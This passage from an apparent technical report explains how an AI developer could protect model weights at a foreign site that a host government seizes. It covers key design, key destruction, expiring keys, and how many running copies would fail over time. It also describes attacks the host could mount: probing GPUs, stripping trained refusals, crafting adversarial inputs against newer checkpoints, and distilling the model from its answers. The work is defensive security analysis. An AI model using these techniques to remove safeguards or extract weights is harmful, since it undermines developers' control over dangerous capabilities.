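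The servers at B and C then have to restart with the new files to clear the old key from their memory. If each site restarts ten servers at a time and each batch takes half an hour, both sites finish in about five hours. The developer can destroy K without interrupting service only after both sites have finished. Until then, it can have the broker refuse requests from site A if the broker's policy can identify that site's chips.

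If the developer encrypted D under a new wrapping key, sent the result to B and C, and then destroyed K, D would still exist and would still open every file the host has. An insider at site B who stole D a month later could send it to the host, which would then have an extracted copy of the weights. The advantage of this method is that the developer would need to send only a few hundred bytes and no server would need to restart.

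The shared key also makes old leaks more dangerous. Someone who stole D from site C a year before the seizure may have had no encrypted files to use it on, but the host now has many. If the host gets the stolen copy of D, it can decrypt those files, and the developer can't prevent this by destroying anything after the seizure.

### A data key for each site

Now suppose each site has its own data key, and each data key has its own wrapping key. If the developer destroys K<sub>A</sub>, sites B and C are unaffected. The developer does not have to encrypt or send anything again, or restart any servers.

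| | One shared data key | One data key per site |
|---|---|---|
| Files that a key stolen from site B can open | Those from all three sites, including the host's duplicates | Those from site B |
| Stored copies disabled by destroying site A's wrapping key | Those at all three sites | Those from site A |
| Weights to encrypt and send again | 1 terabyte each to B and C | None |
| Servers to restart at B and C | 200 | None |
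| Running copies left at site A | 80 | 80 |

The separate wrapping keys matter as much as the separate data keys. Suppose the developer had encrypted D<sub>A</sub>, D<sub>B</sub> and D<sub>C</sub> under a single wrapping key, K. If it deleted its own copy of E(K, D<sub>A</sub>), K could still decrypt the copy on the host's disks. To erase site A, the developer would have to encrypt D<sub>B</sub> and D<sub>C</sub> under a new wrapping key and then destroy K. Rewrapping those two data keys is safe here because neither opens site A's files.

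Separate keys do not help if the key leaks from site A itself. All three sites run the same model, so if the host extracts D<sub>A</sub> from one of the 80 running servers, it can read the same weights that B and C use. The advantage of separate keys is that only a key stolen from site A could unlock the host's files, whereas a shared key could be stolen from any of the three sites.

### Is it better than withholding the key?

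On the day of the seizure, either disabling or destroying the key stops the host from loading more copies of the weights through the broker. But a disabled key can still be stolen later. If we assume a 2 percent chance of theft each year, the chance over three years is about 6 percent. Destroying the key removes this risk unless copies of the key survive.

Destroying a key, instead of only disabling it, also means the developer's staff cannot be pressured into restoring it. The host may keep up the pressure if it doubts that the key is gone, so the developer has to make the destruction credible. A record of the destruction that outsiders can check would help, and the developer should announce beforehand that it will destroy keys after a seizure.

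The protection against coercion has limits. Until the waiting period ends, the host can demand that the developer cancel the deletion. Even afterwards, the developer could send the host a new set of weights from its master copy. Doing so would be a much more conspicuous concession than re-enabling a key, and would probably need more people to agree.

Destroying the key also prevents the developer from reversing its decision. New managers might want to restore service for commercial reasons. If the key were only disabled, they could do so in minutes, and the host could use all its old files again. If it had been destroyed, they would have to deliver the model again, which would at least give them a reason to check who controls the building.

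The developer cannot undo the destruction of a key, but destroying one by mistake would not lose the weights, because the developer has another copy at home. If the seizure turns out to be a false alarm, the developer can encrypt the terabyte of weights under a new key and send it again. AWS's and Google Cloud's warnings about permanent data loss are for customers whose only copy is the encrypted one.

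Destroying the key to the weights also makes any other data encrypted under it unreadable, and some of that data may have no other copy. A customer might have adapted the model on the premises and stored the result only there, or the site might have the only copy of some usage records. Google Cloud also warns that destroying a key can break laws that require companies to retain data. The developer should encrypt customers' data under separate keys from the start, so that it can erase the weights without a legal dispute over the other data.

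This favours disabling the key immediately and scheduling its destruction once the developer is confident the site is lost. If the site has its own keys and the developer has checked its master copy, the developer has little reason to delay destruction for long. If other sites share the key, the developer has to wait until they have moved to a new one before destroying it.

### Recorded key deliveries

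Even if the developer destroys K and every server wipes D, the host may still have an encrypted copy of D. Each time a server at the site started, the broker sent it D over a network the host can monitor. The host could have recorded these messages for years before the seizure at almost no cost, because each is only a few kilobytes long.

The broker encrypts D with the server's temporary public key, and a well-designed server discards the matching private key after use. However, most systems have relied on classical encryption methods, which depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. A host with such a computer could take the public key from the recording, calculate the private key, and recover D. It could then decrypt its stored files to obtain an extracted copy of the weights.

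At site A, each of the 80 running servers received D<sub>A</sub> at least once, and an attacker would need a recording of only one delivery. Attacking the encrypted weights directly would be much harder, because the best known general quantum attack on a 256-bit symmetric key requires about 2<sup>128</sup> steps.

No publicly known quantum computer can carry out this attack yet, and nobody knows when one will. By then, the weights may be so far behind the newest models that few people want them. The threat is therefore much less urgent than a data key left in a running server, but it is easy to prevent.

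The defence is a post-quantum key exchange, which relies on problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve. NIST standardised one such method, ML-KEM, in August 2024. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added it in version 3.5 in April 2025. AWS announced that month that connections to its key service could combine ML-KEM with a classical method, so that an attacker would have to break both. This is AWS's own claim, and it covers only the connection to AWS. A broker built on AWS may not use ML-KEM when it sends the data key to a server abroad.

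A developer should find out where the protected connection ends. If it ends inside the protected environment, a post-quantum connection hides the whole delivery from the host. If it ends at a network gateway in the host's building, the host can record the message it carries, so the message needs its own post-quantum encryption.

Upgrading the broker later does not protect earlier deliveries. If the developer switches to ML-KEM in the site's third year but keeps the same data key, a recording from the first year still contains that key. The developer could re-encrypt the weights under a new key, but the host may have kept the old files. The broker therefore needs post-quantum delivery before it sends the first key to the site.

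## Using new keys for future checkpoints

A seizure doesn't stop the developer from training new models and sending them to its other sites. To keep the new models from the host, the developer encrypts each new checkpoint under a new data key and never releases that key to the seized site. It can do this alone and with almost no extra work, because it has to encrypt the checkpoint anyway. There is also little hurry. In the invented example, the next checkpoint is not due for two months.

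Engineers would probably call this key rotation. But they also use that term for replacing the wrapping key and for re-encrypting old files, and neither of those prevents the host from accessing the next checkpoint.

### Three meanings of rotation

W<sub>1</sub> is the checkpoint at the seized site, D<sub>1</sub> is its data key, and K<sub>1</sub> is the wrapping key that encrypts D<sub>1</sub>. The next checkpoint is W<sub>2</sub>.

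| What the developer does | Effect on the host's files of W<sub>1</sub> | Effect on W<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the wrapping key K<sub>1</sub> | None while K<sub>1</sub> can still decrypt | None |
| Re-encrypts W<sub>1</sub> under a new data key | None, because the host keeps the old files | None |
| Encrypts W<sub>2</sub> under a new, independent data key | None | The host cannot read it without that key |

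In cloud key services, the term usually has the first of these meanings. According to AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys*, a customer can replace its wrapping key on demand or have AWS replace it automatically, once a year by default. AWS encrypts new data with the new version but keeps the old one, and automatically uses the right version to decrypt data. Suppose the developer rotates K<sub>1</sub> on the day of the seizure and does nothing else. If an idle server at the site then passes attestation and sends in its encrypted copy of D<sub>1</sub>, AWS will still use K<sub>1</sub> to recover D<sub>1</sub>.

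Most customers want this, because otherwise every rotation would make their old backups unreadable. AWS also states that rotation does not change any data keys or re-encrypt any data, and that it does not help if somebody has stolen a data key.

The developer should create a separate AWS key for each checkpoint. If it instead rotates one key for each new checkpoint, it cannot delete the old version after a seizure and keep using the newer ones. AWS deletes the versions it generated only when the customer deletes the whole key. A customer that imported its own versions can delete one of them, but the whole key then stops working, including for newer checkpoints. AWS's *Rotate keys manually* advises customers who switch to a new key to leave the original enabled so that they can still read old data. That is good advice for a company's archives, but the developer should ignore it for a seized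 site.

Google Cloud also leaves old versions active after a rotation, but customers can disable or destroy them one at a time.

When AWS rotates a key that has copies in several regions, it sends the new version to all of them. If one of those regions is in the host's country, the wrapping key for the next checkpoint will be there too.

Re-encrypting the old weights takes more work. Google Cloud's *Re-encrypting data* describes decrypting the data with the old key version, encrypting it again with the new one, and then disabling or destroying the old version. Re-encrypting helps only at the developer's other sites, and only if they share a data key with the seized site.

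### Why the new key must be independent

A new data key protects the next checkpoint only if the host cannot work out that key from the old one. NIST's draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) distinguishes two ways of replacing a key. In re-keying, the new key does not depend on the value of the old one. In a "key update", the developer computes each new key from the previous one. The draft forbids key updates in US federal systems because anyone who obtains one key and knows the method can easily calculate all the later ones. The previous revision also disallowed them, according to NIST's *key update* glossary entry.

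Suppose the developer computes its keys with a one-way function H, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse:

- D<sub>2</sub> = H(D<sub>1</sub>)
- D<sub>3</sub> = H(D<sub>2</sub>)
- D<sub>4</sub> = H(D<sub>3</sub>)

If the host extracts D<sub>2</sub> from a running server, it cannot calculate D<sub>1</sub> from it, so the first checkpoint is safe. But it can calculate D<sub>3</sub> and D<sub>4</sub> in a fraction of a second. This kind of chain is useful in a messaging app, where a thief who steals today's key should not be able to read last year's messages. A developer that has lost a site needs to protect the later checkpoints instead, because they are more valuable. With a chain, the host could read them once it obtained the encrypted files, perhaps from a careless employee at another site, and the broker could not stop it.

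The developer could instead compute each data key separately from one master secret M, for example D<sub>1</sub> = H(M, 1) and D<sub>2</sub> = H(M, 2). A draft specification from the IRTF, a research body for internet protocols, calls this the parallel construction and the chain the serial one. The parallel construction is much safer because the host cannot calculate D<sub>2</sub> from D<sub>1</sub>. However, anyone who stole M could calculate every key. Cryptographic erasure would also be harder, because the developer (or somebody who coerces it) can recreate D<sub>1</sub> while M exists, and destroying M might cut off the other checkpoints.

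New random keys avoid both problems and take little storage. A developer with three sites and six checkpoints a year would create 54 data keys in three years, one for each checkpoint at each site. At 32 bytes each, the keys would take up less than two kilobytes.

Even when keys are generated randomly, the way the developer delivers them can let someone with one key obtain the next. Encrypting D<sub>2</sub> under D<sub>1</sub> to send it to a site is convenient because the servers there already have D<sub>1</sub>, but anyone with D<sub>1</sub> and a recording of the message can then decrypt D<sub>2</sub>. Each new key should instead go through its own attestation and release.

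### Small updates to a model the host already has

The developer can update a model at the site without sending a complete set of weights. It can send only the difference, Δ, between the old and new weights, and the site calculates W<sub>2</sub> = W<sub>1</sub> + Δ. Or it can send an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the existing model behaves.

In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe AdaLoc, a method that updates a model by changing only a small group of influential weights, so the owner doesn't have to send out the rest again. In tests on six image and language models, these updates worked about as well as updates that could change any weight. The models, which included BERT, are tiny by current standards, so the results may not hold for a frontier model. But they show that a small file can contain most of the benefit of an update.

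Small updates are convenient for honest sites but risky once the host has an extracted copy of the old weights. An update one percent the size of the one-terabyte checkpoint is 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A host with a readable copy of W<sub>1</sub> can use this file to reconstruct all of W<sub>2</sub>, although the file is nearly useless to anyone who has no other part of the model. The developer therefore has to protect the update as carefully as the full checkpoint.

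The update needs its own data key. If the developer reuses D<sub>1</sub>, a host that has extracted it can decrypt the update too. The update also needs its own key-release policy. A policy that releases the key to any approved server already running W<sub>1</sub> would release it to all 80 running servers at the seized site.

A host without an extracted copy might also benefit. It cannot add Δ to weights it cannot read, but the approved serving software may be able to load adapters while it runs. If this software fetches updates automatically, the developer could accidentally improve the host's 80 running copies. The developer should stop sending updates to the site when it disables the key.

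### Introducing the new checkpoint

NVIDIA's lifecycle table for its Kubernetes design covers new models and new keys in one entry. The developer registers the new encrypted weights, updates the key policy, and retires the old keys. NVIDIA specifies that retirement happens "under model-provider control", so the host has no part in it.

To pass the matching acceptance test in NVIDIA's virtual-machine edition, the system must approve the new weights and key, and the retired key must be unavailable "per policy". The tester keeps the new fingerprints and an audit record. An installation that only rotated its AWS key would probably fail, because the old key version could still be used for decryption. A developer worried about seizures should also test that the broker refuses to give the new key to a server from an excluded site.

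The developer will probably want to keep the old keys for its other sites for a few weeks, in case the new checkpoint is faulty and those sites have to go back to the previous one.

The developer also has to check that the next checkpoint has not already been delivered. A company that wants all its sites to switch to a new model on the same morning may send out the encrypted files a week early. If the seizure happened during that week, the host would have the files of W<sub>2</sub> and lack only the key. If nobody has received the key yet, the developer can destroy it, encrypt W<sub>2</sub> again under a new one, and send the new files to the remaining sites. It has to do this before releasing the original key, because a copy could leak from any site that uses it.

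None of this disables any copy that the host already has.

### How much the host loses

If the host had no alternative to the seized model, it would fall further behind the best models every month. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a host that seized the best model would be about 2 points behind after two months and 14 points behind after a year.

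But the host can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. According to Epoch AI, from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models and scored 8 points lower on the index (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11). Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

If both trends continue, the host's position would develop like this:

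| Time since the seizure | Points behind with the seized model | Points behind with the best open-weight model | Better choice for the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 8 | Seized model |
| 4 months | 5 | 8 | Seized model |
| 7 months | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 12 months | 14 | 8 | Open-weight model |

Withholding later checkpoints therefore sets the host back by at most about 8 points, or roughly seven months of progress at the frontier. The four-month figure is lower mainly because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up when it is not clearly worse than the closed one. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months.

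These estimates are rough. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the real gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus on the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models. The lag also varies by skill, and was about seven months on a furniture assembly test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. The gap would also widen if the leading open developers stopped publishing their weights, which would make withholding new checkpoints more useful.

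The developer can also increase the host's disadvantage before any seizure by sending a weaker model abroad. OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Luna for the UAE before the rest of its family. Luna scores 156 on Epoch AI's index, against 161 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions in Epoch's table. At 14 points a year, that 5-point gap means a host that seized Luna would start about four months further back. Honest customers would also get the weaker model.

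### Old checkpoints can still be dangerous

The seized model keeps its capabilities even as newer models overtake it. Suppose that a model needs an ECI score of 155 to help an amateur through some dangerous laboratory procedure. (No such threshold is known, and a single score would be a poor way to set one.) A seized model that scores 160 could do this in 2026 and still do it in 2030, when the best models might score over 200. By then it would probably be cheaper for the host to run, because hardware improves.

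A seized model adds less danger once anyone can download an equally good one, so a five-year-old checkpoint is less worrying than a new one. The seized model can still add danger, because two models with the same average score can have very different skills. For example, the developer of the open-weight model might have removed dangerous material from its training data, while the developer of the seized model relied on teaching it to refuse, which anyone with an extracted copy can undo.

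How quickly the danger fades also depends on what people can do to protect themselves. If the old model is good at finding flaws in software, newer models can find the same flaws, and companies can fix them. The old model then becomes less useful for attacking organisations that install the fixes. There may be no comparable fix if the old model can help someone make a biological weapon.

The host can also use an old checkpoint to attack the developer's newer models. Wang and colleagues mention that a thief can use a stolen model to create adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model misbehave, and try them on the owner's public service. If W<sub>2</sub> is a further-trained version of W<sub>1</sub>, some inputs that defeat W<sub>1</sub>'s safeguards may well defeat W<sub>2</sub>'s. The developer should therefore test each new checkpoint against attacks prepared with full access to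 the seized one.

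## Copies the host can still use

The eighty servers that were running the model on the day of the seizure are still answering prompts, even though the developer has disabled the site's key, blocked its chips, persuaded the vendors to revoke the chips' certificates, destroyed the wrapping key and withheld the next checkpoint.

The serving software converts each prompt into numbers. The GPUs combine those numbers with the weights in their memory and produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because the weights are already decrypted, this process doesn't need a key or a second attestation, and an outage of the broker, the verifier and the vendor's certificate service would not delay the next answer.

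Revocation could stop some outside customers from using a server, if their software checks the server's attestation before sending it a prompt. The host can leave that check out of its own software.

### What the host gets

The host can use the model through its interface if it can log in. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives the customer's organisation, not the model's developer, control over who may call the model and where the answers go. If that organisation is the host, or takes orders from it, the host can give itself an account. The developer can prevent this by being the only party that issues credentials, but the software inside the protected environment must check them, because the host could replace a login gateway that runs outside it.

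The developer can also no longer read the usage logs for signs of misuse or close abusive accounts, and the host can switch off any filter that runs on an ordinary server. Refusals trained into the model still work, as do filters inside the protected environment.

The host does not get the weights as a file by normal means. According to Gu and colleagues, most of the memory on NVIDIA's H100 GPU (90 percent in their example) can be a protected region that blocks direct reads and writes from outside. Data moving between the CPU and the GPU passes through a shared buffer in encrypted form. The host can change the setting that turns protection on or off, but the change takes effect only when the GPU resets, so the host can't turn off protection while the model is running. The design also calls for wiping the GPU's memory before reuse.

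The host also cannot easily turn eighty running copies into more. Each protected virtual machine encrypts its main memory with its own temporary key, so if the host saved that memory to a file, no other machine could read it. This would not hold if approved software could move a running machine, or its weights, to another server.

Gu and colleagues pieced together parts of this account from patents, presentations and their own experiments, because NVIDIA publishes few detailed specifications. They studied only the H100, so a developer using newer GPUs would need to ask NVIDIA which details have changed.

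### What ends a running copy

A running copy lasts only as long as the memory that holds it. Several ordinary events can clear that memory:

| Event at the site | Effect on the running copy | Does the server need the data key again? |
|---|---|---|
| Power loss | Memory loses its contents, including the temporary memory key | Yes |
| Restart of the server or virtual machine | The same | Yes |
| GPU reset | The GPU loses its weights | Yes, unless the virtual machine still has the key or a second set of decrypted weights |
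| Crash of the serving program | The program has to load the weights again | Yes, with the same exception |
| Loss of the internet connection | None | No |
| A change to keys, policies or certificates | None | No |

The exception in the third and fourth rows concerns servers that keep a decrypted copy of the weights in main memory. Engineers like to do this when there is enough memory because it makes recovery faster. At a seized site, the spare copy would let the host recover from a failed program or a reset GPU without contacting the broker. The developer can prevent this by having the software wipe both the key and the spare copy after loading, but this makes recovery slower for honest customers.

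A sudden loss of power could also leave temporary readable files behind. NVIDIA says that any such files stay in the virtual machine's own storage and that the system cleans them up at shutdown, but a server that loses power has no time to do this. The software should therefore keep these files in memory, or encrypt them with a key that exists only while the virtual machine is running.

The host decides when most of these events happen. NVIDIA's threat model relies on the operator for availability, since the operator can always cut the power, block the network or refuse to start a virtual machine. After a seizure, the host has those powers and wants the servers to stay on. It can install backup power, decline every update that needs a restart, and leave working machines alone, so the developer has to wait for something to break.

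### How quickly the eighty copies would fail

Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 models gives a failure rate for a very large cluster. Over 54 days, a training run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions. The rate for one eight-GPU server follows from this:

- 16,384 GPUs × 54 days = 884,736 GPU-days
- 419 ÷ 884,736 = 0.000474 interruptions per GPU per day, or one every 5.8 years
- 8 × 0.000474 = 0.00379 interruptions per server per day
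- ln 2 ÷ 0.00379 = 183 days

The last figure is the half-life, the time after which half of the copies would have stopped. Some newer systems join 72 GPUs. If one copy of the model needed all 72, its half-life would be about 20 days, because it would fail nine times as often as a copy on eight GPUs. If the system instead ran nine separate copies on eight GPUs each, most failures would probably stop only one copy.

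| Time since the seizure | Eight-GPU copies left, out of 80 | Chance that a 72-GPU copy is still running |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 71 | 36% |
| 90 days | 57 | 5% |
| 183 days | 40 | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 20 | Almost zero |
| 2 years | 5 | Almost zero |

The estimate assumes that servers fail as often in inference as in training, and that each failure forces the server to request the key again. Neither is exactly true. Some of Meta's interruptions came from the network between servers, which a copy that fits on one server doesn't need, and a crashed program may recover locally, as described above. But a seized site may have worse cooling, fewer spare parts and less experienced technicians than Meta. After a year, 40 copies would be left if the true rate were half of Meta's, and 5 if it were double.

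The calculation also treats failures as independent and equally likely every day, but a single power cut could destroy all eighty copies at once. The host could slow the losses by running the model on only a few servers and leaving the rest on but idle, since lightly used GPUs would probably last longer.

Attrition would be a serious problem for a host running a commercial service, because the host would lose three-quarters of its capacity in a year. It would matter much less to a government that only needs answers for a few hundred analysts, because one copy can serve many people at once. At Meta's rate, the last of the eighty copies would survive for about three and a half years on average.

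### Stop commands and expiring keys

The developer can build a stop command into the approved software before delivery. When a server receives a message with the developer's signature, it wipes the weights and shuts down, which could take seconds. The host can keep the message from arriving by unplugging the cable or blocking traffic from the developer's addresses. The command has a better chance in the first minutes, before the host has taken control of the network, or later if the host still serves outside customers. The developer could then send it through an ordinary customer's encrypted connection, where the host might be unable to tell it from a prompt. The developer should send the command as soon as it is confident of a seizure, since it loses almost nothing if the attempt fails. It also has to guard the signing key closely, because a thief who had it could shut down every site that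 accepts the command.

Keys that expire unless the developer renews them are more dependable, because the host gains nothing by blocking messages. OPAQUE's manifest has such a rule, and Google's on-premises Gemini shuts down after 30 minutes without a signal. Decrypted weights remain after a key expires, so the software has to stop serving the model and wipe them. It also needs a clock that the host can't change. Otherwise, a host with a 24-hour key could set the server's clock back every evening so that the key never expired. The software could instead use a protected counter in the processor, if there is one, or allow a fixed number of answers rather than a fixed time. Each renewal should also include a fresh nonce. A short key lifetime limits the host's use of the model, but it also lets a damaged cable take an honest site offline. For frontier weights abroad, a few hours seems a reasonable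 compromise.

### Extracted copies

Even a short permit may give the host time for a physical or side-channel attack, and NVIDIA does not claim to withstand either. Gu and colleagues describe a physical attack that involves opening the GPU's package and probing the connections between the processor and its memory. The threat model excludes this attack because it is "highly impractical in real-world scenarios".

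That judgement is fair for a dishonest technician at a cloud company, who has little time and would have to explain the broken GPU. But a government that has seized the building can break as many GPUs as it likes. It can practise on the twenty idle servers, which hold no readable weights, before risking a running copy. If each attempt on a running server had a 1 percent chance of success, and the attempts were independent, eighty attempts would give a 55 percent chance of at least one success. One success is enough because every running server holds the same weights.

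The host might also find a flaw in the serving software. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such flaws too. At an honest site, the developer might notice thousands of malformed requests and could fix the flaw, but once a site is seized, the developer can no longer monitor it or update the software. The best defence is to keep this software small and have outsiders test it before delivery.

Once the host has extracted a copy of the weights, the developer cannot disable it, because all of the developer's actions work by withholding or destroying a key, or by having the software stop itself. The host can duplicate the file or send it to an ally, and stopping the original eighty servers afterwards would not disable those copies.

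### Models trained on the answers

A host that never gets the weights can still imitate the model by collecting a large set of prompts and the running copy's answers, then training another model, probably an open-weight one, to respond in the same way. It could train this model on the site's 160 idle GPUs, since the training requires neither the developer's weights nor any attestation.

The host could collect the answers quickly. Suppose each running copy generates 1,000 tokens a second across all its users, and the host wants a million worked answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens. Eighty copies could generate them in about 17 hours. A single copy would need 58 days, so even a host that lost all but one of its servers might finish.

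An imitation is likely to be worse than the original, especially on subjects that the prompts didn't cover. It also can't learn directly from answers that the model refuses to give, whereas a host with an extracted copy can remove the refusals. An imitation is therefore a smaller loss for the developer than an extracted copy, but it is just as permanent, because the host trained it and needs no key from the developer to run it.

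An expiring key can limit the damage if it expires early enough. With a one-hour key, the eighty copies could write at most 288 million tokens, about 6 percent of what the host wanted. A 24-hour key could give them time to write all of it. The developer could also limit how fast each server writes, though this would slow the service for everyone. Neither measure helps if the host spent the previous year collecting answers as a paying customer.

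### Switching off the chips remotely

NVIDIA says it can't disable its GPUs remotely, so by its account it couldn't turn off the eighty servers if the developer asked. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argues that a built-in switch would help hackers and create a single point of failure. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip introduced in 1993 that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip.

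NVIDIA has a commercial reason to deny that its GPUs have a secret off switch, since foreign customers might avoid chips that an American company could turn off. Outsiders can't fully check the denial because much of the GPU's firmware is closed. Even so, a developer would be unwise to rely on such a switch.

A remote switch would also have the same weakness as a stop command, because the host could disconnect the GPUs from the network. For a switch to work at a seized site, the chip would have to stop unless somebody kept renewing its permission. Hospitals and banks that use the same GPUs would then depend on those renewals too. Expiring keys in the developer's own software are much narrower, because they stop one model and leave the chip working.

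NVIDIA does offer remote monitoring. In November 2026, it announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for US export audits, and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It began as an optional service for tracking faults and power use.

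Fleet Intelligence can't stop a GPU. According to NVIDIA, the program that runs on each server is read-only and does not change the server's configuration. It can check a GPU's attestation daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, not on older Hopper chips such as the H100. The host could also remove the program or block its reports. For a developer, it would be useful mainly as a warning. If eighty servers stopped reporting at once, the developer would have reason to contact the site.

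Under a proposed US law, companies that make advanced AI chips would have to keep track of where the chips are and report any that seem to have reached prohibited users. The Chip Security Act would impose both requirements, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The final text was still to come.

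The earlier versions are about finding chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March, which would give the government up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic site inspections could count as one. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June mentions a possible duty to report chips whose mechanism can't confirm they are still where they should be, including after tampering. Neither passage requires anyone to shut down a chip.

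The act's location check might not detect a seizure, because the act is meant to catch chips on their way to countries such as China. When a host takes over a building, the GPUs stay at their approved address, so the check would find nothing wrong. If the host later shipped them to a country on the US government's list, the GPUs might fail the check. The Commerce Department would then receive a report, but the GPUs would still work.
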